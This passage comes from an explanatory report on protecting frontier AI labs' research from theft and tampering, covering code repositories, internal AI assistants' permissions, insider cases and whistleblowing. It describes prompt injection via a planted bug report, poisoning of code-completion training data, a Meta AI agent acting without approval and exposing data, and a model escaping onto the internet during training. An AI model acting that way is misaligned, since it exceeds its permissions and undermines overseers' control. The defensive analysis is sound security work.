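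Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, although dealing with METR was part of his job. Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the researchers' letter as reported in The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

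Balesni's precaution resembles the sanitised summary that Dr Chen receives at ISL3, except that the compartment's owner approves Dr Chen's summary and the system records the transfer. If a lab offers its safety staff a quick route like this, they have less reason to use private channels, and the lab has a record to consult if a dispute arises.

Labs have also been reluctant to share designs with outside evaluators. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access", but told its employees not to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

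Admitting safety staff to a compartment adds little risk. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak in a given year, adding five reviewers to a compartment of 30 raises the yearly chance of a leak from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent. The risk grows if the same five people join every compartment, because they then become the most valuable targets in the company. Using separate reviewers for each compartment would avoid this, but they might miss a danger that arises only when the lab combines two projects.

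## Research code and the AI tools that read it

Closing Ines's chat channel does little good if every engineer at the lab can open the code that implements her method. The code may even be more valuable to steal than her document, because it has to include every setting that makes the method work, including any the document leaves out. Labs keep code in repositories, which store the current and earlier versions of each file.

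### One repository for most of the code

A monorepo is a single repository that holds most of a company's code. Google has used one for most of its history. OpenAI also used one, according to the five people who described its practices to Reuters.

In a monorepo, someone who improves the program that feeds text into a training run can update every program that depends on it in the same change, so all teams get the new version together. If each team had its own repository, some would still be using the old version months later. That would make experiments harder to compare, because a difference between two runs could come from different versions of the tool rather than the idea under test. A monorepo also gives new staff only one set of tools to learn.

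The drawback is that Git, the software most companies use to manage code, has no read permissions for individual folders. Anyone allowed to copy a repository gets all of it, including abandoned branches. So an engineer who needs the billing code also gets Ines's forty lines.

Reuters' sources said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. People familiar with the company's systems told the Wall Street Journal much the same. According to the article in Mint, they described the monorepo as a large store of algorithmic secrets that make the models faster and more efficient, but they did not think it contained the weights.

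OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, as NDTV reported.

These statements may all be true. A lab could restrict access to the recipe for its next model and still keep its code for fast training in the monorepo, because every project uses that code. But a technique that makes every training run cheaper is what RAND means by an algorithmic insight, whether or not OpenAI would call it a critical detail. "Much of" also allows for the possibility that some sensitive work has not moved. Some of the sources, however, may have described arrangements that OpenAI has since changed. It would be useful to know how many accounts can read each valuable technique, but only OpenAI can count them.

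Widely shared code is the hardest to move out, since everyone's programs would stop working without it. For ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest having the lab's build system add the sensitive part only when a job runs and remove it afterwards. Other teams could then train models with Ines's method without having her forty lines on their machines. Someone who controlled the training servers could still copy the lines during the run.

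Splitting code into separate repositories doesn't help if the same people can read all of them. In May 2026 an intruder broke into the internal systems of GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its monorepo. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a tampered code-editor add-on on one employee's device and took about 3,800 repositories. GitHub had divided its code among thousands of repositories, but one compromised device was apparently enough to reach them.

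### Controls on reading

**Read access by project** means an engineer can open only the repositories for her own work. A lab usually sets write access separately.

A week before GitHub detected its intruder, malware infected two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached only a limited subset of repositories that the two could open. It took some passwords and keys but no other code. The same group, TeamPCP, seems to have been behind both attacks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* names the group in OpenAI's case, and Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* reports that GitHub's intruder used the name. A common attacker makes it more plausible that OpenAI's narrower permissions limited the theft, but the malware at OpenAI was designed to collect credentials, so it may have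 ignored research code that it could have copied.

**Temporary access** limits reading further. Suppose 30 engineers each need the training repository for five days in every 90. If they have permanent access, an intruder can use any of their 30 accounts. If access lapses after each use, the average number of useful accounts on any day is

30 × 5 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.7.

An intruder can request access from an account he has taken over, so somebody has to check the reason for each request. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require a stated justification, such as a work ticket, for each grant of administrator rights. A lab could use the same system for sensitive code.

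The lab controls the settings of a **managed workstation**, so it can enforce updates and encryption, and wipe the machine if it is stolen. A remote workstation adds protection by keeping the code on a server in the lab's data centre and sending only a picture of the screen to the engineer's laptop. Someone who steals the laptop gets no code. Malware on the laptop can still capture what the engineer looks at or type commands into her session, but it can't simply copy a folder of code. Both kinds of workstation mainly protect the code from being read, but they also make tampering harder because an attacker has fewer ways to run his own software on a machine that can change the code.

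**Alerts on bulk copying** warn the security team when an account downloads far more than usual. They don't guard against tampering, since a harmful change can be a single line. If GitHub had blocked any account that copied more than 50 repositories in a day, a thief would have got about 1.3 per cent of the 3,800 repositories on the first day. These alerts are useless for a monorepo on laptops, because every new engineer copies all of it in her first week. Remote workstations solve this problem too, since hardly anyone then has a good reason to download the code.

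**Scanning for stored passwords and keys** helps a lab find them before an intruder can use a database password to read the database or a signing key to tamper with products. The repositories that the malware reached at OpenAI included signing certificates, which prove to a computer that an app really comes from the company. OpenAI found no misuse, but it replaced the certificates and told everyone with its Mac apps to update them by 12 June. A scan works best before the code enters the repository, because a password deleted later stays in the file's history and the lab has to cancel it as well.

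### Controls on changes

**Two-person approval** keeps a change out of the shared code until a second person accepts it. It guards only against tampering and doesn't stop anyone from reading the code. Hacktron's researchers were able to read files in OpenAI's monorepo, but the harmless change they proposed was never merged.

OpenAI uses Codex to check changes to its code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). This is sensible as an extra check. But if Ines's assistant writes a change and Ines approves it, only one person has been involved, and an intruder in her account could do both. The second approval should therefore come from somebody else's account.

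**Pinned dependencies** guard against tampering by strangers. Dependencies are packages of other people's code that a program needs. Pinning fixes the exact version of each package, so a new version enters the lab's software only after somebody has checked it.

The infection at OpenAI began with a dependency on TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages. They had tampered with TanStack's code to read the files of anyone who installed it, so controlling changes to code can also prevent theft.

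OpenAI had already begun to install a setting that blocks any package younger than a minimum age. This works because other people usually discover a poisoned package soon after its release. OpenAI said the new settings would have blocked the download, but the two infected devices had not received them yet. Waiting also delays genuine security fixes, so a lab needs a quick way to approve those by hand.

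Waiting to install a package may be more reliable than checking where it came from. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* says that the malware could reportedly produce valid provenance records. Such a record certifies which system built a package and how. If attackers have taken over that system, the record is accurate even though the package is malicious.

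Careless changes by a lab's own staff can be dangerous too. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often altered these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

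### What an agent can find

The size of a large, disorderly repository used to give it some protection. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's dense, complicated monorepo may have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material.

Suppose a monorepo contains ten million lines, and an expert can skim 1,000 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take her 10,000 hours, or about five working years. An AI model processes text in fragments called tokens. At ten tokens a line and an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, one complete reading would cost

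10,000,000 × 10 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $300.

A real agent would search the code first and read much less of it. It would misunderstand some of what it found, but even an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could afford to have it try again. At 40 bytes a line, the code comes to 400 megabytes, which the attacker could copy in under seven minutes at one megabyte per second. He may not need to copy it if he can question the lab's own assistant.

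Labs give their staff such assistants because they make information easier to find, and an intruder would want one for the same reason. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe an assistant that answers questions about the company's data. OpenAI's data platform had more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets, and finding the right table could be among the slowest parts of an analysis. The assistant also reads Slack, Google Docs and Notion, and it uses Codex to work out from the code what each table contains. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* reports that the company relies on it widely.

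### One question under two permission designs

Marek, a marketing analyst at Ines's lab, wants to write about the efficiency of its latest model. He asks the internal assistant why training it took less computing power than planned. Four items in the lab's systems are relevant to his question.

| Item | Who may open it | Assistant with its own broad access | Assistant with Marek's access |
|---|---|---|---|
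| Announcement that training came in under budget | All staff | Reads it | Reads it |
| Ines's design document | A dozen reviewers | Reads it | Cannot open it |
| Her code and settings | The training team | Reads them | Cannot open them |
| The log of her thirty failed runs | The training team | Reads it | Cannot open it |

An assistant with its own broad access tells Marek that the team saved the cleanest text for the last tenth of the run. It also gives him the settings and, if he asks, the variants that failed. Marek has done nothing wrong, but he now has the whole method, and so would anyone who had stolen his login. The document's access log may not show his name, because the assistant opened it with its own account.

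An assistant that inherits Marek's permissions can tell him only that training came in under budget, and perhaps suggest that he ask the training team. OpenAI's data assistant works this way. Xu and colleagues call its access "strictly pass-through", and say that when a user lacks permission, the assistant says so or turns to data the user may see. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets smarter* reports that OpenAI promised customers similar limits when linking ChatGPT to company files.

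An AI assistant can leak information even when it refuses a request. If it tells a user that he may not open "Saving the cleanest text for the last tenth of training", he learns the idea from the title. Labs can avoid this by giving sensitive projects neutral codewords. They can also have the assistant leave out restricted items without mentioning them, but then honest users won't know whom to ask for access.

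The lab has to check the user's permissions before the AI assistant reads anything. If the assistant reads documents the user isn't allowed to see and has instructions to keep them secret, a persistent user may persuade it to reveal them. In OpenAI's system, a separate retrieval service controls access when the assistant fetches a document.

Summaries and memories are harder to control. OpenAI's assistant can save a correction from one employee and use it to answer others, and Codex regularly reads code and stores descriptions of what it finds. If a description draws on a restricted file, it should have the same restrictions as the file. Otherwise Marek could use the description to learn what is in a file he isn't allowed to open. A lab can't restrict a model trained on its own code in the same way, because nobody can attach a permission to something the model has learned. From ISL2 upwards,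 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want a lab to review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary.

### When the assistant works for a whole channel

OpenAI sells *workspace agents*, which are assistants that one employee builds and others share. They use both designs. In ChatGPT, an agent can use each person's own connection to an app, if the app supports this. In Slack, it generally uses a shared connection or one that its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause to check each person's login, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

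If Ines built such an assistant with her own connection to the code and put it in a channel of 200 people, all 200 might be able to query her repository. A careful lab would give the assistant an account that can open only what every member of the channel may open, and would have to recheck that access whenever somebody joined. Administrators can also decide who may publish agents with shared connections, and by default a person must approve any action that changes something.

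An assistant that inherits its user's permissions is only as restricted as that user. If all 3,000 employees can read the monorepo, such an assistant will explain any part of it to any of them. The engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI could have used even a perfectly designed assistant to find executives' travel plans if the company let him open the documents.

An assistant can also widen other people's access by mistake. In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who should not have seen it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta classed it as "Sev 1", according to OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Employees could have copied a lot of data in that time. The OECD labels its summary of the incident as AI-generated,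 so some details may be wrong.

### Instructions in outside text

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. An outsider can exploit this by writing instructions into something the model will read, a technique called prompt injection.

Suppose Ines asks her assistant to summarise a stranger's bug report, which contains a hidden request to look up the lab's training settings and include them in a public reply. Pass-through permissions don't prevent this, because Ines is allowed to open the settings and the assistant is acting for her. In 2025, researchers demonstrated this type of attack against GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the attack extracted source code, cloud-service keys and details of undisclosed software flaws from victims'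 private repositories. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often criminals used it.

The attack works only if the assistant can read private material, receive text from strangers and send information out. A lab can remove one of these abilities for each task. For example, the assistant that reads bug reports could have no access to research code, and the one that reads research code could have no internet connection. This is less convenient than using one assistant for everything, but it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

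Outside text can also lead to tampering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which researchers planted crafted files in the training data of code-completion tools. The tools then suggested insecure code in situations the researchers had chosen, while their overall accuracy stayed the same. Two-person approval gives some protection against this if the second person reads the code carefully.

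OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company also monitors every internal use of frontier models with tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training got onto the internet in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. That was quick for an escape during training, but the same response would protect research code less well, since 18 minutes at one megabyte per second is enough to copy the 400-megabyte monorepo twice.

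### RAND's ban on outside coding assistants

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would stop developers who work with sensitive insights from using cloud coding assistants that communicate with an outside vendor. These assistants send parts of the code to the vendor's computers, where the lab's controls don't apply. The objection is stronger if the vendor is a rival lab.

A ban like this would force most companies to give up the best tools. A frontier lab can use its own model instead, and for OpenAI's staff, Codex is an in-house tool. But the name of RAND's measure refers to "nonlocal" assistants in general, and it should be read strictly because Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code through ChatGPT, which OpenAI itself runs and offers to the public. A lab that wants ISL4 protection should therefore run a separate assistant on internal servers, where no account on its public service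 can reach it.

Giving up AI tools altogether would also weaken a lab's defences. OpenAI uses models to search its systems for excessive permissions, and AI sorts almost all of the company's security alerts before a person sees them, Help Net Security reports. A model needs very broad access to search for excessive permissions. OpenAI advises companies to begin with read-only scans, which prevent tampering but not leaks. The lab also has to restrict who can query the scanner and who receives its findings, or the scanner will itself be an over-permissioned assistant.

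Local assistants also put the weights at risk. If a lab with ten isolated compartments puts its best model in each, it has ten more copies of the weights to guard. An older model, or one whose weights are already public, would be less helpful to the developers, but stealing it would gain a thief little or nothing.

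## Insiders: hiring, monitoring and departure

Thirty engineers can open Ines's code because they need it for their work. Security keys and compartments keep other people away from it, but they don't stop one of the thirty from copying it for a rival. To prevent that, a lab has to monitor its own staff from the day it hires them to the day they leave.

### Four kinds of insider

A **careless** insider exposes secrets without meaning harm. In 2023 engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with it, and the company then banned such tools.

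A **departing** insider takes files to a new employer or his own company, and may not think of this as theft. CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has collected insider cases since 2001, calls one type the "entitled independent", who takes work he helped create because he feels it belongs to him.

Lawsuits between AI companies often concern departing staff. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he sold about $7 million of its shares, copied confidential files about its Grok model and resigned three days later. In November 2026 OpenAI made a similar accusation against a man who had worked there for six months before returning to Apple. WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026) reports that he allegedly sent dozens of documents about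 prototypes to his own phone numbers. OpenAI was answering a lawsuit from Apple, so it had a reason to state its complaint strongly.

A **recruited** insider takes the job honestly, and a government later persuades, bribes or threatens him. The criminal complaint in *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (2019) accused two former Twitter employees of acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. One of them, an engineer whose job did not require access to users' data, allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts. He left the country, and a jury convicted the other, Abouammo, in 2022.

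A **planted** insider applies for the job in order to steal. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which sells phishing training, announced that it had hired a remote software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. The company noticed him when malware began to load onto the laptop it had sent him.

A pop-up warning may stop a careless employee but not a planted spy, who expects it and has a way around it. A security team rarely knows which kind it is dealing with, and even a court may be unable to decide.

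### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its supercomputing data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Some articles give 500, the figure from the original 2024 charges. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

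While Ding was copying the files, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded another Chinese company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he didn't tell Google about either, and that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

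The indictment explains how he avoided detection. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. He also wasn't greedy. If he spread the uploads evenly, they came to about

1,000 files ÷ 346 days ≈ 3 files per day,

which is too few to trigger an alert on bulk copying.

Google first noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Google locked his laptop and searched his network history only after learning, a few days later, that he had introduced himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' conference in Beijing. In the search, it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

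Google had evidence of the uploads in its records for more than a year before the news from Beijing prompted it to search them. A search on 8 December would have found the same uploads three weeks sooner.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that a rational jury could not have concluded beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit when he took the files. The Wall Street Journal still wrote in October that Ding had given the material to China, which the remaining convictions do not support.

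On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions do not require a jury, so they add little to the evidence about his intentions. Based on what the court has accepted so far, he was a departing insider who wanted to start a company.

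### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the device had a microphone and that Amazon sold the model for $24.

OpenAI said it had used its own AI to identify Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer it had hired in July 2025. He had no authority to use the room. It had no camera in late September, but other cameras had recorded him nearby. Security staff then installed a camera inside, which prosecutors say recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October. OpenAI found a similar device in his bag at about the same time, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio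 recorder*.

According to the complaint, Alfozan also asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where senior leaders sat. Someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder, listen to it remotely and encrypt its memory card. The family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

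Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said his client had booked the flight beforehand. Pernik asked people not to draw conclusions from Alfozan's nationality, and pointed out that the charge concerned recording, not work for a foreign government.

One of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, prosecutor Nick Parker told a hearing on 24 November, and dozens of these came from OpenAI meetings. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that he also mentioned trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. A week earlier, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets, committed espionage or acted for a foreign government.

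Both statements could be accurate. An engineer may have trade secrets on his computer because his job requires them. The material might also be the recordings themselves, since Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) says prosecutors think some of them may concern trade secrets.

Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew, stay in northern California and have no contact with OpenAI's staff. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial judge, again Chhabria, worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should.

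If the allegations are true, most software controls would have been useless against the recorder, because it did not touch OpenAI's files or network. OpenAI has said it found no sign that Alfozan inappropriately accessed source code, weights or customer data. Somebody who searched the room found the device two days after its alleged installation. A lab can search the few rooms where executives discuss sensitive matters every week.

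### Screening before and after hiring

A background check covers an applicant's identity, education, previous jobs and criminal record. It works against people who have already done something wrong under their own name. KnowBe4's recruit passed by using the identity of a real American with a clean record. A lab can close this gap by having every new employee show identity documents in person and collect their laptop at the office.

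Ding would have passed too, because he had worked at several Silicon Valley companies and started copying files three years after Google hired him. Alfozan had studied at MIT and spent five years at Meta. Whatever a court decides about him, an employer had no obvious reason in his past to reject him.

A lab could also repeat the check every year by asking staff to declare outside jobs and company directorships. For people in its most sensitive teams, it could compare the declarations with public company registers. Ding would presumably have lied about Zhisuan, but the lab might have caught the lie by checking a register, and a false declaration is much easier to prove than an intention to steal. Governments investigate people more deeply before granting security clearances, but that did not stop Snowden, who had one.

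### Training against casual questioning

OpenAI trains its staff to be wary of outsiders who seem friendly, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted. In one training scenario, an employee takes a child to a playground in San Francisco, where another parent, who is a spy, regularly turns up, makes small talk and asks about work.

Trainers also tell a story about a US diplomat in Russia. Foreign spies sent a blond woman with champagne to his hotel room. When he declined, they sent a redheaded woman, and then a young man.

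The practical advice is less dramatic:

- Do not wear clothes with the company's logo outside the office.
- Use a screen filter on public transport.
- Wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case someone has recruited a cleaner.

These habits take almost no effort. A researcher is harder to pick out in a café without a logo on her jacket, and nobody can read research notes off a whiteboard that has been wiped. The playground scenario is harder to act on, since nearly every parent who asks about work is just being polite.

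Nobody seems to have measured whether such training reduces leaks. I would expect little from it, because in the hospital trial of phishing training, trained staff clicked almost as often as untrained staff. But the lesson about reporting probably applies here too. If five researchers each mention the same curious stranger, the security team can see a pattern that none of them could. This requires staff to be confident that admitting "I may have said too much" won't get them into trouble.

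### Watching files and behaviour

Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects or blocks sensitive material as it leaves approved systems. It runs on laptops, on the company's network or inside its cloud services. It can look for a label such as "highly restricted" or a pattern such as the format of an encryption key. It can also store a fingerprint of each passage in a sensitive document and check outgoing text for matches.

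Software that recognises internal code can prevent careless leaks. If an engineer pastes forty lines of it into an outside chatbot, the software prompts her to confirm that she wants to send them, and she will probably cancel. Someone who wants to steal the code can change it until the software no longer recognises it. Ding's PDFs may have escaped notice in this way, and an AI model can now reword a whole document in seconds.

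An insider can bypass DLP entirely by photographing a screen. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against three engineers accused of taking material from Google and other companies and sending some of it to Iran. The indictment alleges that they photographed screens to avoid detection.

Behaviour analytics software learns what is normal for each user or device and flags unusual activity. If Ines usually opens twenty documents a day, all from the training team, the software might flag a day on which she opens 400 or a week of browsing in the chip team's files. It doesn't have to recognise the content, so it still works if a thief rewords what he takes. But a patient thief can stay within his normal range, as Ding may have done at three files a day. If someone has been stealing since his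 first week, the software will have learned the theft as part of his normal behaviour.

Such detectors are hard to test because companies have few confirmed cases of theft. CERT therefore published artificial logs from an invented company with thieves among its staff, and many researchers have used them. Good results on these logs show only that a detector can find the kinds of theft that CERT's researchers thought of.

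Musk has said that Tesla once identified a leaker by spacing each copy of an email slightly differently. Such a mark identifies only the copy that leaked. Investigators need further evidence before they accuse its recipient, who may have left a printout on a train or had their account taken over by an intruder.

### Why most flagged employees are innocent

Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 staff are stealing research. The lab's software catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest employees, which would be an excellent result.

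- Thieves flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Honest employees flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- Share of flagged employees who are thieves: 4.5 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 8 per cent

About 11 in 12 of the people the software flags have done nothing wrong. The software is still useful, because a flagged person's chance of having done something wrong is one in 12, up from one in 1,000 before the flag, but that is far too low to justify dismissing somebody.

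False alarms also accumulate. If the software assesses each employee every month and its errors are independent, an honest employee has a 1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in a year. At that rate, the software would flag about 570 honest employees a year. In practice, it would probably flag some people repeatedly, such as an engineer who works at night, so fewer employees would be affected but each of them more often.

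A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. Suppose reviewers examine the 54 or so people flagged in one round, correctly identify 90 per cent of the thieves among them and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. One of the five thieves has now been missed, but about four thieves and two or three honest employees remain under suspicion, so roughly 62 per cent of the suspects are guilty.

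A sensible procedure after a flag would go like this:

1. An analyst looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project or a deadline. The analyst does not need to see the employee's name or nationality at this stage.
2. If there is none, the analyst preserves the logs and looks for separate evidence, such as uploads to a personal account. The search should cover the employee's whole history at the lab.
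3. A manager outside the security team, together with a lawyer, decides whether to open an investigation. Meanwhile, the lab can remove access that the employee's current work does not require.
4. Somebody asks the employee, unless this would allow a suspected thief to destroy evidence.
5. The lab records the outcome. If the employee was innocent, it restores the access and adjusts the software.

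Reviewing 50 people for two hours each takes 100 hours, which a lab can manage every month. Fully investigating all 50 would cost far more and frighten many honest people.

### When somebody leaves

CERT found that most people in its intellectual-property cases took at least some of the material within a month of leaving. In 2011 its researchers therefore suggested that companies automatically search a departing employee's email and file transfers for the 30 days before and after they leave. Li, who allegedly copied xAI's files three days before he resigned, fits the pattern.

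The pattern may partly reflect how thefts are detected. Companies look hardest at people who are about to leave, so they catch more thieves in that month and miss more of those who started stealing earlier. CERT's database also contains only discovered thefts.

Even so, a detector is more useful for checking leavers than for checking everyone, because thieves are more common among leavers. Suppose 600 of the 5,000 staff leave in a year, including four of the five thieves. The same software would flag 3.6 thieves and about six honest people, so 38 per cent of those flagged would be guilty, compared with 8 per cent when everyone is checked.

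A 30-day search would have missed most of what Ding took, because his main uploads ended nearly eight months before he resigned. According to NDTV Profit, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he left. But he did so from his personal account, which Google's staff monitoring may not have covered. For people who knew a lab's most valuable techniques, the search should go back at least a year, and the lab has to keep its logs that long.

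The rest of an exit procedure depends mostly on speed. A researcher who keeps full access through a three-month notice period has three months to copy files after deciding to leave. The personnel department should therefore tell the security team about a resignation the same day. The team can then limit the leaver's access to what the handover requires, and on the last day close the account, cancel its tokens and collect the laptop. Guest accounts, shared passwords and private chat groups are easy to forget.

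At the exit interview, a manager should name the projects that the leaver has to keep confidential. This gives honest leavers clear limits, which matters because many sincerely believe that the code they wrote is theirs to keep. It also makes it harder to plead ignorance in court. The leaver will still remember the work, however. California, where most frontier labs are based, voids nearly all noncompete agreements, so a lab there usually cannot keep that knowledge from a rival.

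### Foreign nationals

A lab might try to avoid the risk of foreign governments recruiting its staff by not hiring foreigners. According to the Wall Street Journal's article in Mint, several Trump administration officials see technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

Nationality is a very poor filter for insiders, although it may carry some information about risk because foreign governments put pressure on their own citizens, sometimes through relatives at home. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom are thieves, and that 1,000 of the staff, including three of the thieves, come from one country. The share of thieves in that group is 0.3 per cent, six times the 0.05 per cent among everyone else, but 997 of the 1,000 are innocent. If the lab dismissed them all, it would lose a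 fifth of its staff and still employ two thieves.

The loss would be especially large in AI because much of the world's top talent in the field comes from China. Researchers who felt unwelcome could also legally take their knowledge to a Chinese lab, which might do more harm than the thefts.

US law rules out most such policies anyway. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship. Both Ding and Alfozan were permanent residents. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires citizenship, or where a job needs a clearance.

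US export rules treat showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. The rules exempt permanent residents. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking whether they could see controlled technology.

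Monitoring can also introduce bias. Software that flags foreign phone calls, trips abroad or work at odd hours will flag immigrants more often, since many have family in other time zones. More flags lead to more investigations, which uncover more offences and can make the original suspicion look correct. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had encouraged prejudice against people of Chinese descent. A lab can reduce this bias by basing flags on what people do with its files and by comparing how often the software wrongly flags different groups.

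### People who have something to report

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can't distinguish a researcher who copies documents for a regulator from one who copies them for a rival. It can block both, and a marked document will identify both.

US law gives the first researcher some protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This covers a researcher who thinks her lab is deceiving its investors, but it does not clearly cover one who thinks a new model is dangerous though legal.

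Thirteen current and former AI researchers, most of them from OpenAI, argued in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient. Those protections focus on illegal conduct, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried the signatories. A California law has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It protects staff responsible for safety at large AI developers when they report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to journalists or outside researchers.

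Confidentiality agreements can silence people even where the law would protect them, because few employees want to risk a legal dispute with their employer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the article appeared, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

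The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang raises the same difficulty. If OpenAI is right that they mishandled sensitive information, it had a reason to act. But other safety researchers may conclude that talking to outside evaluators is dangerous, and the company will then hear about fewer problems.

A lab can keep its monitoring and still let staff report concerns. Confidentiality agreements can state that staff may go to regulators. Someone outside the security team, ideally outside the company, can receive complaints and hold the supporting documents, so that staff don't have to sneak them out. The security team can promise not to use document marks or chat logs to identify people who reported this way, and an outside auditor can check that it keeps the promise. If a thief claims to be a whistleblower, the claim is easy to test by checking whether a regulator received the documents.

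### Trust and supportive management

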